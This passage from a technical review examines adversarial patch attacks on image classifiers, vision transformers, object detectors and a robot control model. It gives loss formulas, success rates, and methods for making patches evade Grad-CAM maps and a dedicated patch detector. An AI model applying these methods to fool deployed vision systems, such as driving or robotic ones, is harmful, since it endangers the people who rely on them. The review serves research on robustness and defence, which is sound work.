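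More recent defences also look for strong activations. *SpaNN* (2025) applies a series of thresholds to the first convolutional layer and searches for clusters among the values above each threshold. Yu and colleagues found the largest ratio at the other end of the network, so a patch may be easy to locate in a layer where it has not yet had much effect. Their pooling argument doesn't apply directly to vision transformers, in which a patch can also capture attention between tokens.

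### Features that many images share

Strong local evidence explains how a patch can decide the output for one photograph, but not why the same patch works in thousands of others. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed a geometric explanation of this effect for faint noise covering the whole image. For each photograph, they computed the smallest change that would alter its label. This change points toward the nearest decision boundary, the border between two labels in the space of all possible images. If the boundaries around different photographs had unrelated orientations, no single small pattern could move most of the photographs across them.

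On CaffeNet, an early convolutional network, most of these directions lay near a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image has pixel values. Adding a random direction within the 100 most important dimensions to new photographs changed nearly 38% of the labels, compared with 10% for a random direction in the full space. The optimized universal pattern changed about 85% at the same strength, so the subspace explains only part of its success.

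The experiment shows that one pattern can exploit something common to many images. However, it explains universality better than it explains patches, because a patch may push an image far beyond the nearest boundary.

Resemblance to the target class may help a patch decide the output, but it isn't enough on its own. Karmon and colleagues noticed fur, eyes, beaks and overall shapes of the target class in their patches, some of which looked like miniature versions of the target. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) tested natural pictures of the target class as patches on ResNet-50, covering a sixteenth of the image. These pictures produced an average confidence of only 0.24% in the target, compared with the 0.1% that an equal split among 1,000 classes would give.

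Casper and colleagues then looked for features that influence the network without depicting the target. Instead of optimizing the patch's pixels, they optimized the internal values of a trained image generator. This generator served as a generative prior, confining the patch to natural-looking pictures. Patches that made the network label bees as flies contained coloured circles, so the researchers suspected that a traffic light might have the same effect and pasted one into a photograph of a bee. The network had labelled the original "bee" with 55% confidence, and it labelled the new picture "fly" with 97%.

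The traffic light was not optimized, so hidden pixel noise cannot explain its effect. The network must have associated something visible in it with flies, at least when a bee was also present. Patches that turned traffic lights into flies looked different, which means that the useful feature depends on the rest of the image. The averaging example omits this dependence because its cells contribute independently. The evidence is suggestive but does not measure a success rate, because the researchers tried up to ten natural pictures for most such combinations and displayed the six images out of 50 on which the chosen picture worked best.

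*Detect and Suppress* (2026) attacked π0.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. In two test settings, an optimized patch lowered the robot's success rate to 46.8% and 26.0%, while an ordinary picture of a robot gripper lowered it further, to 30.4% and 4.4%. Natural pictures of toasters and other target classes had worked poorly as attacks on classifiers. One likely reason for the difference is that the attack on the robot only had to disrupt the task, and a gripper is highly relevant to a robot arm.

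The proposed defence suppresses internal features linked to the attack whenever a detector finds signs of an attack. This raised the robot's success rate under the gripper attack to 46.4% and 33.6%. Without the detector, the success rate fell to 0%. The robot probably also needs the suppressed features for normal operation, which would make it hard to remove the weakness by deleting them.

### What saliency maps can and cannot establish

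Saliency maps show how much each region of an image matters to the output, so they seem to be a direct test of the salience hypothesis. Karmon and colleagues made these maps by gradually changing pixels across the whole of an attacked image until the network gave the original label again, then recording where the changes were largest. In one image, a patch had made the network classify a sports car as an "iPod" with 98% confidence. The largest changes were at the front of the car, and the patch barely changed.

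They repeated this for 28 universal patches on 100 photographs each, and checked whether the most heavily changed square of 42 by 42 pixels overlapped the patch. With valid colours, the square overlapped the patch in about 5% of cases when they added up the changes in each square, and in less than 1% when they used the largest single change. With out-of-range values, it overlapped in 0.5% of cases or fewer. They concluded that the patch is not especially salient to the network.

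A square placed at random would overlap a patch in the corner about 2.7% of the time, so the 5% figure is above chance and the other percentages are below it. Photographs also tend to have their main object near the middle, which would make repairs in the corner less likely whatever effect the patch had.

A more basic problem is that a gradient measures sensitivity, not contribution. In the banana example, adding one unit to any cell's "toaster" score raises the average by 1/49, whether the cell already supplies 0 units or 480. A map of these gradients would be flat even though one cell decides the result. The LaVAN maps therefore show that changing the patch was not the easiest way to repair the image, but the patch may still have supplied most of the evidence for the wrong label.

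Grad-CAM, a widely used alternative, comes closer to measuring contribution. It multiplies the activation of each feature at a location by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that feature, adds up the products and discards negative totals. In the banana example, it would highlight the attacker's cell. Subramanya and colleagues applied it to the network VGG19 on 50,000 photographs, with image-specific patches that covered 8.2% of the image. On average, 76.3% of the map's intensity fell inside the patch. Patches are very salient by this measure, so the disagreement between the two teams of 2017 and 2018 comes at least partly from different definitions of "salient".

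But Grad-CAM can also miss a patch. Subramanya and colleagues added a penalty to the attacker's loss for any intensity inside the patch:

loss = classification loss for the target + λ · (Grad-CAM intensity inside the patch),

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The share of intensity inside the patch fell to 6.8%, less than a uniform map would put there. The patches still produced the target label in 77.9% of images, down from almost 100%. Only the pixels inside the patch had changed, so the cause of the new label had to be there, and the map pointed elsewhere.

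The attack also partly hid the patches from a different method, which slides a small black square over the image and records how far the score falls. On the PASCAL VOC network, the share of intensity inside the patch fell from 80.4% to 31.6%, although the attack had been optimized only against Grad-CAM.

Some universal patches barely appear in Grad-CAM maps even without such training. For most target classes in PASCAL VOC, ordinary patches were clearly visible in the maps, but the "bus" patch received 0.0% of the intensity and the "plant" patch 1.1%. Both still produced their target class in more than 92% of images. A bright region is therefore a reason to suspect a patch, but the map cannot show that a dark region is harmless.

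Defences that use saliency to find patches can miss them. When Dutta and Zhang checked their nearly invisible, image-specific patches with Grad-CAM on several networks, the most strongly highlighted region did not overlap the patch in about 70% of cases.

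## Vision transformers and convolutional networks compared

A ResNet gives every position in its final feature map the same weight when it averages the evidence for each class. A vision transformer computes its attention weights from each image, so a patch can change how much each region affects the output as well as the features computed there. Since 2021, researchers have disagreed about whether this makes transformers easier or harder to fool than convolutional networks.

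### How one token can draw attention from all the others

Most of the transformers in these studies cut an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 tokens of 16 by 16 pixels. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and adds a class token, which does not represent any pixels and collects the information used to predict the label. In every layer, the 197 tokens exchange information through self-attention.

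The layer computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of token i's query and token j's key gives a score for how much j matters to i:

Z_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d,

where d is the length of the vectors. The softmax function, which classifiers also use for class probabilities, turns these scores into attention weights:

α_ij = e^(Z_ij) / Σ_m e^(Z_im).

The new content of token i is the sum of all 197 values, each multiplied by its weight. A layer has several attention heads, which do this calculation in parallel with different queries, keys and values.

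Because of the exponential, one token with a high score can get almost all the weight. If the 197 scores are equal, each token gets about 0.5%. If one score is 5 higher than the rest, its token gets 43%, and if it is 10 higher, the token gets 99%. An attacker who controls that token then controls nearly all the information that token i receives from the image.

A patch that decides the label this way usually has to attract many queries at once. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, explain that this may not be much harder than attracting one, because the queries can lie close together, with the keys in a separate cluster some distance away. Moving a single key towards the queries then raises its score with all of them. In a simulation with random inputs, they looked for the smallest change to one token that would make at least 95% of queries give it 99% of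 their attention. The change needed was smaller when the vectors were longer, when the average input was further from zero, and when the matrices that produce queries and keys had larger weights.

Trained transformers tend to meet these conditions. For the matrix weights, Lovisotto and colleagues measured the largest singular value of the combined query and key matrices, which is the largest factor by which they can amplify a change. In the first layer, it was 0.80 before training and, after training, 61 in ViT-B and 175 in DeiT-B.

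### Early claims that transformers are more robust

The first comparisons favoured transformers. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021), Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues blacked out randomly chosen tiles of ImageNet photographs. With half of each image missing, the transformer DeiT-S classified 70% of the images correctly, compared with 0.1% for ResNet50, a convolutional network of about the same size. They also reported that transformers resist adversarial perturbations better than convolutional networks do.

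A black tile removes evidence but doesn't add false evidence, so the occlusion test provides little information about how a model responds to a patch. Training also differed, because DeiT models learn from heavily altered copies of their training images and a standard ResNet does not. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) criticizes early studies more broadly for often comparing large, extensively pre-trained transformers with smaller convolutional networks.

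Bai and colleagues tried to remove these differences in 2021. According to *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), they trained ResNet-50 with the same recipe as DeiT-S, and the two were then equally robust to several attacks, including one that used texture patches. The transformer kept its advantage on unusual and corrupted photographs. *PatchCensor* (2021) contrasts the tie under attack with another matched comparison from the same year, which found transformers much more vulnerable to patches. The type of attack may explain the disagreement, since an attacker limited to textures has less freedom than one who can optimize the pixels freely.

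### The matched comparison by Gu and colleagues

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, compared DeiT-small with ResNet50 and DeiT-tiny with ResNet18. They trained both ResNets with the same recipe as the DeiT models. DeiT-small and ResNet50 are close in size (22 and 25 million parameters) and in accuracy on clean images (79.9% and 78.8%). DeiT-tiny and ResNet18 are less closely matched, with 5 and 12 million parameters and clean accuracies of 72.2% and 69.4%.

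The attack used the method of Karmon and colleagues, restricted to valid colours, and optimised a separate patch for each image. Each search started from random noise and ran for up to 10,000 steps to make the correct label less likely. The patch covered exactly one token, or about 0.5% of the image, and further experiments attacked two, three or four tokens. The fooling rate is the share of images misclassified under attack, among those that both models in the pair had classified correctly.

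For comparison, Gu and colleagues also applied 15 kinds of natural corruption, at the highest strength, to randomly chosen tiles.

| Fooling rate | DeiT-small | ResNet50 | DeiT-tiny | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token attacked | 61.5% | 30.6% | 63.3% | 39.4% |
| 2 tokens attacked | 95.4% | 59.3% | 95.8% | 73.8% |
| 4 tokens attacked | 100% | 87.2% | 100% | 96.1% |
| 96 tokens corrupted | 7.4% | 18.2% | 14.6% | 31.6% |
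| All 196 tokens corrupted | 38.9% | 49.8% | 55.9% | 61.3% |

With one attacked token, DeiT-small failed twice as often as ResNet50. Under natural corruption, ResNet50 failed more often, so resistance to natural corruption does not reliably predict resistance to a patch. The gap between the DeiTs and the ResNets is easiest to see with very small patches. Both DeiT models already failed 100% of the time at four tokens, or 2% of the image, so a larger patch could only narrow the gap.

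DeiT-small was also more vulnerable than ResNet50 when the attacker aimed for a randomly chosen wrong label, with attack success rates of 24.9% and 7.4% respectively. Successful searches also took fewer steps on the transformers, with an average minimum of 294 on DeiT-small and 455 on ResNet50.

Gu and colleagues took such care over training because details of a network's design and training can greatly change its robustness. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 with weight standardization, which rescales the network's weights, had a fooling rate of 51.3%. Adding group normalization, which rescales the activations, raised the rate to 71.1% with almost no change in clean accuracy. The matched pairs still normalize activations differently, with batch normalization in ResNets and layer normalization in DeiT, so the 31-point gap between DeiT-small and ResNet50 is not enough to show that attention is responsible.

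### Position and alignment with the token grid

A patch worked about equally well anywhere in the image on DeiT, but on the ResNets it worked best near the centre. Gu and colleagues found that patches near the centre still worked best on ResNet when they selected photographs with the main object in a corner, so the usual central position of objects does not seem to explain the pattern. They suggest that central pixels influence more of a ResNet's neurons than corner pixels do. A study that places every patch in a corner therefore makes convolutional networks look more robust than they are.

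DeiT is also sensitive to how a patch lines up with its tokens. When Gu and colleagues shifted a finished patch by one pixel, its fooling rate on DeiT-small fell below 0.3%. When they shifted it by 16 pixels, so it exactly covered the neighbouring token, the rate was just over 8%. On DeiT-tiny, the fooling rate was about 2.5% after the one-pixel shift and about 29% after the 16-pixel shift. On ResNet50, the rate stayed below 0.5% for every shifted patch.

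Gu and colleagues describe the aligned patches as still highly effective, which is fair for DeiT-tiny but overstates the result for DeiT-small, where the figure fell from 61.5% to 8%. In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found a similar decline with distance. Their patches for one token still worked on neighbouring tokens but did little on distant ones.

Misalignment weakens the attack much less if the attacker accounts for it when optimizing the patch. When Gu and colleagues placed the patch at a random location before optimizing it, so that it could overlap several tokens without filling any, the fooling rate on DeiT-small was 47.9%, still higher than on ResNet. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) argues that attackers need methods that account for misalignment, because a patch in a real scene will rarely line up with the grid. Expectation over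 transformation is one such method if it includes random positions.

### Evidence that attention is the cause

Gu and colleagues measured how much of the gradient map lay inside the patch, a test they took from Karmon and colleagues. A patch of one token covers 0.5% of the image. On DeiT-small it contained 2.0% of the total gradient for the correct class, about four times its share of the area, and on ResNet50 it contained 0.4%. This is consistent with the patch drawing attention in the transformer, but a gradient measures sensitivity rather than contribution, and in both models nearly all of the gradient lay outside the patch.

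Tests on other architectures give better evidence about the cause. MLP-Mixer also cuts the image into tokens but has no attention, and its fooling rate was 31.4%, close to ResNet50's. Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows and shifts them between layers, was as robust as the convolutional networks. LeViT, which combines convolution with attention, fell between the convolutional networks and the standard vision transformers. Attention over the whole image is therefore a more likely cause of the weakness than cutting the image into tokens, although these models differ in other ways too.

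If a few very large attention weights cause the errors, reducing them should help. Gu and colleagues divided all scores by a temperature T greater than 1 before the softmax:

α_ij = e^(Z_ij / T) / Σ_m e^(Z_im / T).

In the earlier example, a token whose score is 10 higher than the others gets 99% of the attention. At temperature T = 2, the lead shrinks to 5 and the weight to 43%. In experiments, this smoothed attention made DeiT more robust at the temperatures tested, with little loss of accuracy on clean images. It also helped LeViT but made almost no difference to Swin, as expected if local windows already prevent one token from dominating.

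However, the remedy does not cap the influence an attacker can gain. With T = 2, an attacker who can increase the lead from 10 to 20 regains the 99%. PatchGuard's certified defence, by contrast, removes the strongest block of evidence however strong it is.

### Attacks aimed at attention

Gu and colleagues used an attack designed for convolutional networks. Fu and colleagues designed one for transformers, which they call Patch-Fool. It picks the token that receives the most attention in the fifth layer and optimizes the pixels there to maximize

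classification loss + λ · (attention that the token receives, summed over layers),

where λ sets the weight of the second term. They used the official pre-trained models, without matching the training, and 2,500 ImageNet photographs. For the ResNets, they placed the patch where the gradients were largest.

Even without the attention term, an attack on one token reduced accuracy to 6.3% for DeiT-S and 24.0% for ResNet-50. The largest models, DeiT-B and ResNet-152, were nearly tied at 22.1% and 22.6%, but attacking two tokens reduced their accuracy to 1.3% and 7.4%. The attention term lowered DeiT-B's accuracy under the one-token attack only to 19.0%, and Fu and colleagues had to remove conflicts between the gradients of the two terms to achieve this. When they simply added the terms together, the attack was much weaker, leaving accuracy at 63.5%.

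Lovisotto and colleagues offer a reason that attention is hard to attack through the usual gradients. Once the softmax puts nearly all the attention weight on a few tokens, small changes in the attention scores hardly affect the weights. In a typical case, the gradient through the weights was about 20 times smaller than that through the values. An ordinary search therefore treats the weights as almost fixed and mostly changes the content of the patch's token.

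Their own attack, Attention-Fool, avoids the problem by raising the scores before the softmax. For one head and one layer, the extra term is the average score of the patch's key over all n queries:

L = (1/n) Σ_j Z_jp,

where p is the patch's token. A smooth version of the maximum then combines the heads and layers, so that the search can concentrate on those that are easiest to mislead. A variant uses only the class token's query. Lovisotto and colleagues tested this variant with a patch of 16 by 16 pixels in the top left corner of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, again with a separate search for each one.

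| Accuracy | Clean | Standard loss | With class-token attention term |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 80.6% | 49.0% | not applicable |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, 384-pixel input | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |

Most of the difference between the transformers and ResNet50 appears even with the standard loss. The attention term matters most for the larger input, where the patch covers only 0.17% of the image. The corner position favours ResNet50, as Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge, and the models differ in size and training. Their experiment is therefore weaker evidence about architecture than the matched comparison, but it shows how small a successful patch can be. The same idea worked against the detector DETR, where a patch covering less than 0.64% of the image lowered one version's mAP from 54.4 to 2.1.

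### Sparse and mild changes

Patch-Fool also has a sparse variant, which limits how many pixels the attacker may change, and a mild variant, which limits how much each pixel's value may change. Both can reverse the models' robustness ranking. The table gives the models' accuracy under attack.

| Changes allowed | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| One token, no limit | 6.3% | 24.0% |
| 0.5% of all pixels, within one token | 7.9% | 24.0% |
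| 0.5% of all pixels, anywhere | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.05% of all pixels, within one token | 69.0% | 57.0% |
| One token, each pixel by at most 128 of 255 | 14.5% | 24.6% |
| One token, each pixel by at most 8 of 255 | 66.8% | 51.2% |

Half a per cent of the image is about 250 pixels, almost a whole token. The transformer did worse than ResNet-50 when the attacker concentrated those pixels in one token, but slightly better when the attacker could scatter them over the image. Fu and colleagues conclude that which network is more robust depends on how densely and how strongly the attacker changes each token. This would also explain why transformers looked more robust in tests with faint noise over the whole image. In one such test, DeiT-S kept 53.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 35.0%.

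The result for mild changes is less certain than it appears in the table. Gu and colleagues also limited changes to 8 of 255 and found the opposite, with fooling rates of 4.1% for DeiT-small and 2.9% for ResNet-50. They compared models with matched training, which Fu and colleagues did not. Fu and colleagues also chose the most sensitive location on each image for the ResNets, and location matters more for a ResNet than for a transformer. In their one-token tests without a limit on strength, using sensitive locations instead of random ones cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 31.6% to 24.0%.

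Training against faint noise almost removed the accuracy gap between the smallest pair of models, DeiT-Ti and ResNet-18, under a Patch-Fool attack on one token. DeiT-Ti's accuracy rose from 4.0% to 22.5%, and ResNet-18's rose from 12.7% to 23.5%. With four attacked tokens, DeiT-Ti was still behind after this training, at 0.7% against 2.7%.

### Universal patches and newer models

All of these attacks used image-specific patches and white-box access. Gu and colleagues say they rejected universal and black-box attacks because such attacks fool very few images when the patch covers only one token. The original toaster patch had to cover about 10% of the image, twenty times the area of one token. An image-specific patch of that size would fool nearly every model in the comparison.

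Gu and colleagues came closest to testing universal patches when they took patches optimized for a single photograph and reused them on others. Patches the size of one token fooled DeiT-tiny on 6.4% of the other photographs and ResNet18 on 3.4%. With patches covering a quarter of the image, the rates were 21.5% for DeiT-tiny and 10.6% for ResNet18, and among the larger models, 13.4% for DeiT-small and 8.1% for ResNet50. The transformers were again easier to fool. Gu and colleagues also optimized patches over many images and positions to examine their patterns, and could recognize parts of the target object in them for both DeiT and ResNet, but did not report how often these patches worked.

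A proper test could plausibly go either way. If the queries cluster in a similar place for most images, a patch that attracts them in one photograph should attract them in others, so capturing attention would be a good universal strategy. But the patch would also have to stay aligned or work without alignment, and the advantage of attacking a single token may disappear once the patch covers twenty. Lovisotto and colleagues cite earlier studies that considered transformers more robust, including against universal patches. They suspect that these studies overestimated robustness because standard attacks neglect the attention weights, but their own patches were image-specific.

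In Kumar and Agarwal's test of universal patches, Swin-Tiny and ViT-B/16 each lost about two percentage points of accuracy, while the five convolutional networks not used to compute the patches lost between 22 and 36. With noise added as well as a patch, the two transformers still classified between 63% and 68% of images correctly, but none of the convolutional networks reached 20%.

Kumar and Agarwal attribute the transformers' better results to global attention. Their experiment does not support that explanation well, because Swin-Tiny restricts attention to local windows and did about as well as ViT-B/16. The results also cannot be used to rank the two families, because all the patches came from convolutional networks and patches often transfer poorly between families.

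In *STRAP-ViT*, Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026) computed patches directly on two transformers, ViT-B/16 and the newer DINOv2, using four white-box methods, including those of Brown and colleagues and Karmon and colleagues. Their threat model assumes one patch that works across images and covers up to about 5% of each. They found that tokens containing part of a patch look unusual before the first attention layer. Their defence compares the numbers in each token with the average for clean images at the same position, then alters the two to eight most unusual tokens. Altering enough tokens to cover half of the patch restored accuracy to within two or three percentage points of the clean level. They attacked only transformers, so their results do not show whether transformers or convolutional networks are more vulnerable.

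*Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) computed separate patches for three convolutional networks and the transformer Segformer, all of which assign a class to every pixel of a street scene. It used a patch of random noise as a control. The accuracy score of the convolutional network PIDNet-L was 0.90 with the noise patch and 0.79 with a patch computed on that network. Patches computed on the convolutional networks mostly changed predictions close to the patch. This suggests that attention helps an attacker by letting a patch affect predictions farther away, which matters more when a model labels every part of a scene than when it gives the whole scene one label.

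The best-supported finding is that transformers with global attention are more vulnerable than similar ResNets to a small, strong patch that a white-box attacker fits to one image. This is not true of all transformers, since Swin matched the convolutional networks in the same experiments. It is not yet known which architecture is more vulnerable to universal patches. A test would need to compute patches separately on each model of a matched pair, place them at random, vary their size, and include a noise patch as a control.

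## Detector experiments: patches that suppress objects they do not touch

Brown and colleagues predicted that a detector would recognize the objects around a toaster patch as before. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *DPATCH*, tried the patch on Faster R-CNN, and in the example they show, the detector still recognized every object. Their explanation is that Faster R-CNN considers many regions, so the patch would have to change far more results than it can reach. This is only one example, but a larger test had a similar result. Kumar and Agarwal pasted classifier patches into COCO photographs, and Faster R-CNN and four versions of YOLO (v8 to v11) lost only 3.0 to 4.4 points of mAP. Some of that loss probably comes from patches that covered objects.

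The prediction thus holds up fairly well for patches made for classifiers. It fails for patches optimized against the detector itself.

### DPatch: the patch as the only true object

In training, a detector compares its output with a list of the objects that are really in the picture, each with a box and a class. Liu and colleagues replaced this list with a single entry, a box that exactly encloses the patch, with a label of the attacker's choice. They then searched for the patch p that minimizes

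E [ L( A(p, x, s); target label, patch box ) ],

where s is the position of the patch in image x and L is the detector's usual training loss. This loss has one part for boxes and one for classes, so the search works on both at once. In the ideal result, the detector finds the patch, gives it the chosen label and finds nothing else.

For the untargeted attack, Liu and colleagues give a different formula, which maximizes the loss on the true objects. But in the training procedure they describe, the patch is again treated as the only object, this time with the label 0.

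The experiments used PASCAL VOC 2007, a dataset with 20 object classes. The default patch was a 40-by-40-pixel square in the top left corner, covering less than 1% of a typical photograph in the dataset.

| mAP on PASCAL VOC 2007 | Faster R-CNN | YOLO |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 75.10 | 65.70 |
| Untargeted DPatch | 2.90 | 0.00 |
| Targeted DPatch | 0.98 | 1.85 |
| DPatch computed on the other detector | 1.72 | 0.02 |
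| DPatch computed on COCO | 28.00 | 24.34 |

Some of these figures are inconsistent. The paper's text gives an untargeted mAP of 0 for both detectors, but the table for Faster R-CNN lists 2.90. The table for YOLO lists 0.00, but the values for the 20 classes average about 3.4. The targeted values for Faster R-CNN average 1.44, not the reported 0.98.

The errors barely change the size of the effect. Seven of the YOLO classes score 9.10, and most of the others score at or near zero. The older VOC scoring method averages precision at 11 levels of recall, so a class gets one eleventh, or 9.09, if its most confident box is correct and the detector finds less than a tenth of the objects. The difference between 0 and 3.4 may therefore reflect only a few remaining correct boxes. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) still lists the disputed fall from 65.70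 to 0.00 in its comparison of patch attacks.

The choice of target class made a much larger difference. On Faster R-CNN, patches labelled "cow" and "tv" reduced mAP to 0.38 and 0.98, but "bike" and "boat" reduced it only to about 25 and 34. With the "bike" patch, the class part of the loss fell almost to zero after 100,000 iterations of training the patch, while the box part stayed high even after 200,000. The patch had become recognizable as a bike but not easy to locate, and the detector drew oddly shaped boxes.

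Liu and colleagues also varied the size and location of the patch. Enlarging the "cow" patch from 20 to 80 pixels a side, sixteen times the area, lowered mAP from 0.38 to 0.29. The smallest patch had already brought mAP close to zero, so the test could hardly have shown an effect of size. For location, they compared a "bike" patch fixed in the corner with one that they moved at random during training. The mAP was 25.14 with the fixed patch and 25.51 with the moving one, and they concluded that location does not matter. However, the moving patch was closer to the objects on average but also had to work in every location, and these two differences may have cancelled out.

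The strangest result is that YOLO did worse with a patch computed on Faster R-CNN than with one computed on YOLO itself, even though attacks normally weaken when transferred to another model. The 20-by-20-pixel patch is also much smaller than the toaster patch.

### The clipping dispute

A year later, Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, pointed out that Liu and colleagues had never clipped the patch to valid colours. An attacker would therefore have to feed the patch's values directly to the network rather than through an ordinary image file or a camera. Extreme values may well disturb almost any network, which would explain why the patch transferred so easily, though neither team tested this.

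Lee and Kolter also changed the loss. They kept the list of true objects, y, and looked for the patch that maximizes

E [ J( h(A(p, x, t)), y ) ],

where h is the detector, t a random transformation of the patch and J the training loss. This is essentially the formula that Liu and colleagues gave for their untargeted attack but did not follow in the procedure they described. Lee and Kolter used only the sign of the gradient to update each pixel, and clipped the patch after every step.

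Lee and Kolter suspect that DPatch's single false object is a poor target. The patch belongs to one cell of YOLO's grid, and that cell dominates the loss, so the search can make the loss small just by making the patch easy to recognize. If the detector also finds a horse elsewhere, the loss may penalize the horse's objectness score, but not its box or class, because the false labels have no entry for the horse. In practice, the detector often found the patch with high confidence and still found everything else. If the loss is computed against the true objects instead, every cell that a real object overlaps contributes to it, and it rises most when the detector misses all of those objects.

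They tested both methods on YOLOv3 with COCO photographs, at three confidence thresholds.

| mAP | Threshold 0.001 | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 55.4 | 50.3 | 40.9 |
| DPatch, unclipped | 9.2 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| Lee and Kolter, unclipped | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| DPatch, clipped | 39.6 | 34.7 | 26.8 |
| Lee and Kolter, clipped | 13.8 | 10.4 | 7.2 |

When limited to valid colours, DPatch left most of the detector's accuracy intact, while Lee and Kolter's patch removed most of it. At a threshold of 0.001, their clipped patch reduced mAP from 55.4 to 13.8, a 75% drop. At a threshold of 0.5, it reduced mAP from 40.9 to 7.2, an 82% drop. Lee and Kolter summarize the result as a drop from 55.4 to a single-digit mAP, which mixes the two thresholds.

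The table may also overstate the effect of clipping on DPatch, because other conditions changed too. The unclipped patches always measured 120 by 120 pixels, about 8% of the image, and sat in the top left corner. The clipped ones varied between 80 and 120 pixels a side, appeared anywhere in the image, and underwent small rotations and large changes in brightness. These differences may explain part of the rise from 9.2 to 39.6. The comparison between the two losses is fair, because the conditions were the same for both patches each time.

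It is less clear how much of the damage happened at a distance, because a patch at a random position sometimes covers an object. Lee and Kolter describe the clipped DPatch as only marginally better than a random image, but they give no mAP for a random image, so we cannot subtract the damage caused by covering objects.

False detections on the patch can also lower mAP, even if the detector misses nothing. In the earlier example with four people and a lamp post, average precision without a patch was 0.69. Suppose a patch leaves all those scores unchanged but adds one false "person" box with a score of 0.95 to each of the two photographs. The correct boxes then rank 3, 4 and 6, and average precision falls by about half, to (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/6) / 4 = 0.33, although the detector finds the same people. Something like this may have happened with Lee and Kolter's patch, which developed zebra stripes.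 At the lowest threshold, zebras had the lowest average precision of any class, 1.27%.

Lee and Kolter printed the patch on ordinary paper and held it in front of a webcam that fed YOLOv3 in real time. The detector lost objects that the patch did not touch, including moving ones, as long as the patch stayed still. The effect was weaker on objects farther away. When the patch was at the side of the picture, it had to be larger to suppress distant objects, and it failed on those the detector was most confident about. Pictures and a video show that the effect can survive printing, but there is no count of attempts.

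Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, later measured this decline with distance. They pasted a patch made with Lee and Kolter's method at many positions in a picture of a fixed indoor scene and recorded YOLOv3's confidence score for a tennis racket. The patch stopped working once its edge was about 400 pixels from the racket's bounding box. They expect this distance to vary with the size of the patch, the resolution and the object. Their result contradicts Liu and colleagues' claim that location does not matter, at least for patches in valid colours.

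### How a distant patch can act at all

A poster on a wall can make a detector miss a car that a person would still see, because the detector uses the car's surroundings as evidence. Early detectors such as R-CNN ran the network separately on each proposed region, so the rest of the image could not affect the prediction for that region. YOLO and Faster R-CNN process the whole image at once, which is much faster but lets distant regions influence each prediction. In DETR, distant regions can also influence predictions through attention, which Lovisotto and colleagues exploited.

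Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, designed an experiment to isolate this route. For each of the 20 VOC classes, they computed a universal patch to make YOLOv2 miss that class. Each patch covered just under 6% of the image, in the top left corner. They used only photographs in which no object of the attacked class overlapped the patch, and they removed false detections at the patch before computing mAP.

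Under these conditions, mAP fell from 76.9 to 56.2. Neither covered objects nor false boxes on the patch can explain the drop. In a parallel test of image-specific patches, three controls in the same corner (a white square, random noise and a picture of an unrelated object) each left mAP within 0.3 points of its normal value, so the computed pattern is responsible. This is the cleanest evidence that a patch can suppress objects it does not touch, but the effect is much smaller than in the other two studies.

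The effect also varied widely between classes. Average precision fell from 79 to 30 for aeroplanes and from 88 to 42 for trains, but only from 75 to 65 for people, and it barely fell for dining tables. On KITTI, a dataset of street scenes, patches in the same corner lowered average precision from 59.0 to 31.8 for cars and from 51.7 to 34.2 for pedestrians.

Saha and colleagues call this a blindness attack, but their loss targeted only the probability of the correct class, not objectness, so the detector may still have drawn boxes around some of the objects but mislabeled them. When the researchers attacked objectness instead, with image-specific patches, mAP fell by a similar amount, 17.5 points.

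If patches suppress objects they do not touch by exploiting context, a detector that cannot use information from beyond an object's immediate surroundings should be immune. Saha and colleagues tested this by reducing the filters in YOLOv2's last layers to 1×1, which shrinks the image region that influences each prediction. They computed new patches for this version and for two others that were trained differently.

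| Version of YOLOv2 | mAP without patch | mAP with universal patch |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.9 | 56.2 |
| Small filters in the last layers | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| Trained with objects pasted into unrelated scenes | 65.7 | 60.4 |
| Grad-Defense | 76.1 | 64.8 |

The patch did not lower the score of the version with small filters, which strongly supports the explanation. But that version had already lost 17 points without any attack, so using it as a defense would do more harm than the patch does.

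Grad-Defense, the remedy they propose, discourages the use of context instead of making it impossible. Let y be the detector's confidence in an object with box B, and let A_ijk be the activation of feature k at position (i, j) in a middle layer. The influence of each position is

β_ij = Σ_k | ∂y / ∂A_ijk |,

which they divide by its total over the whole map, so that the shares add up to one. During training, they add the loss

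−Σ β_ij, over all positions inside B.

This loss is lowest when all the influence comes from inside the box. Grad-Defense lowered mAP on clean images by less than a point and cut the damage from 20.6 to 11.3 points. Some damage is expected to remain because the loss penalizes the gradient on training images and does not limit what an attacker can do with an unusual pattern.

Other defences did worse. A separate network for detecting patches caught 98% of the original ones. Saha and colleagues then optimized new patches to fool both this network and YOLOv2. The new patches evaded detection about 94% of the time and were nearly as harmful to YOLOv2 as the originals.

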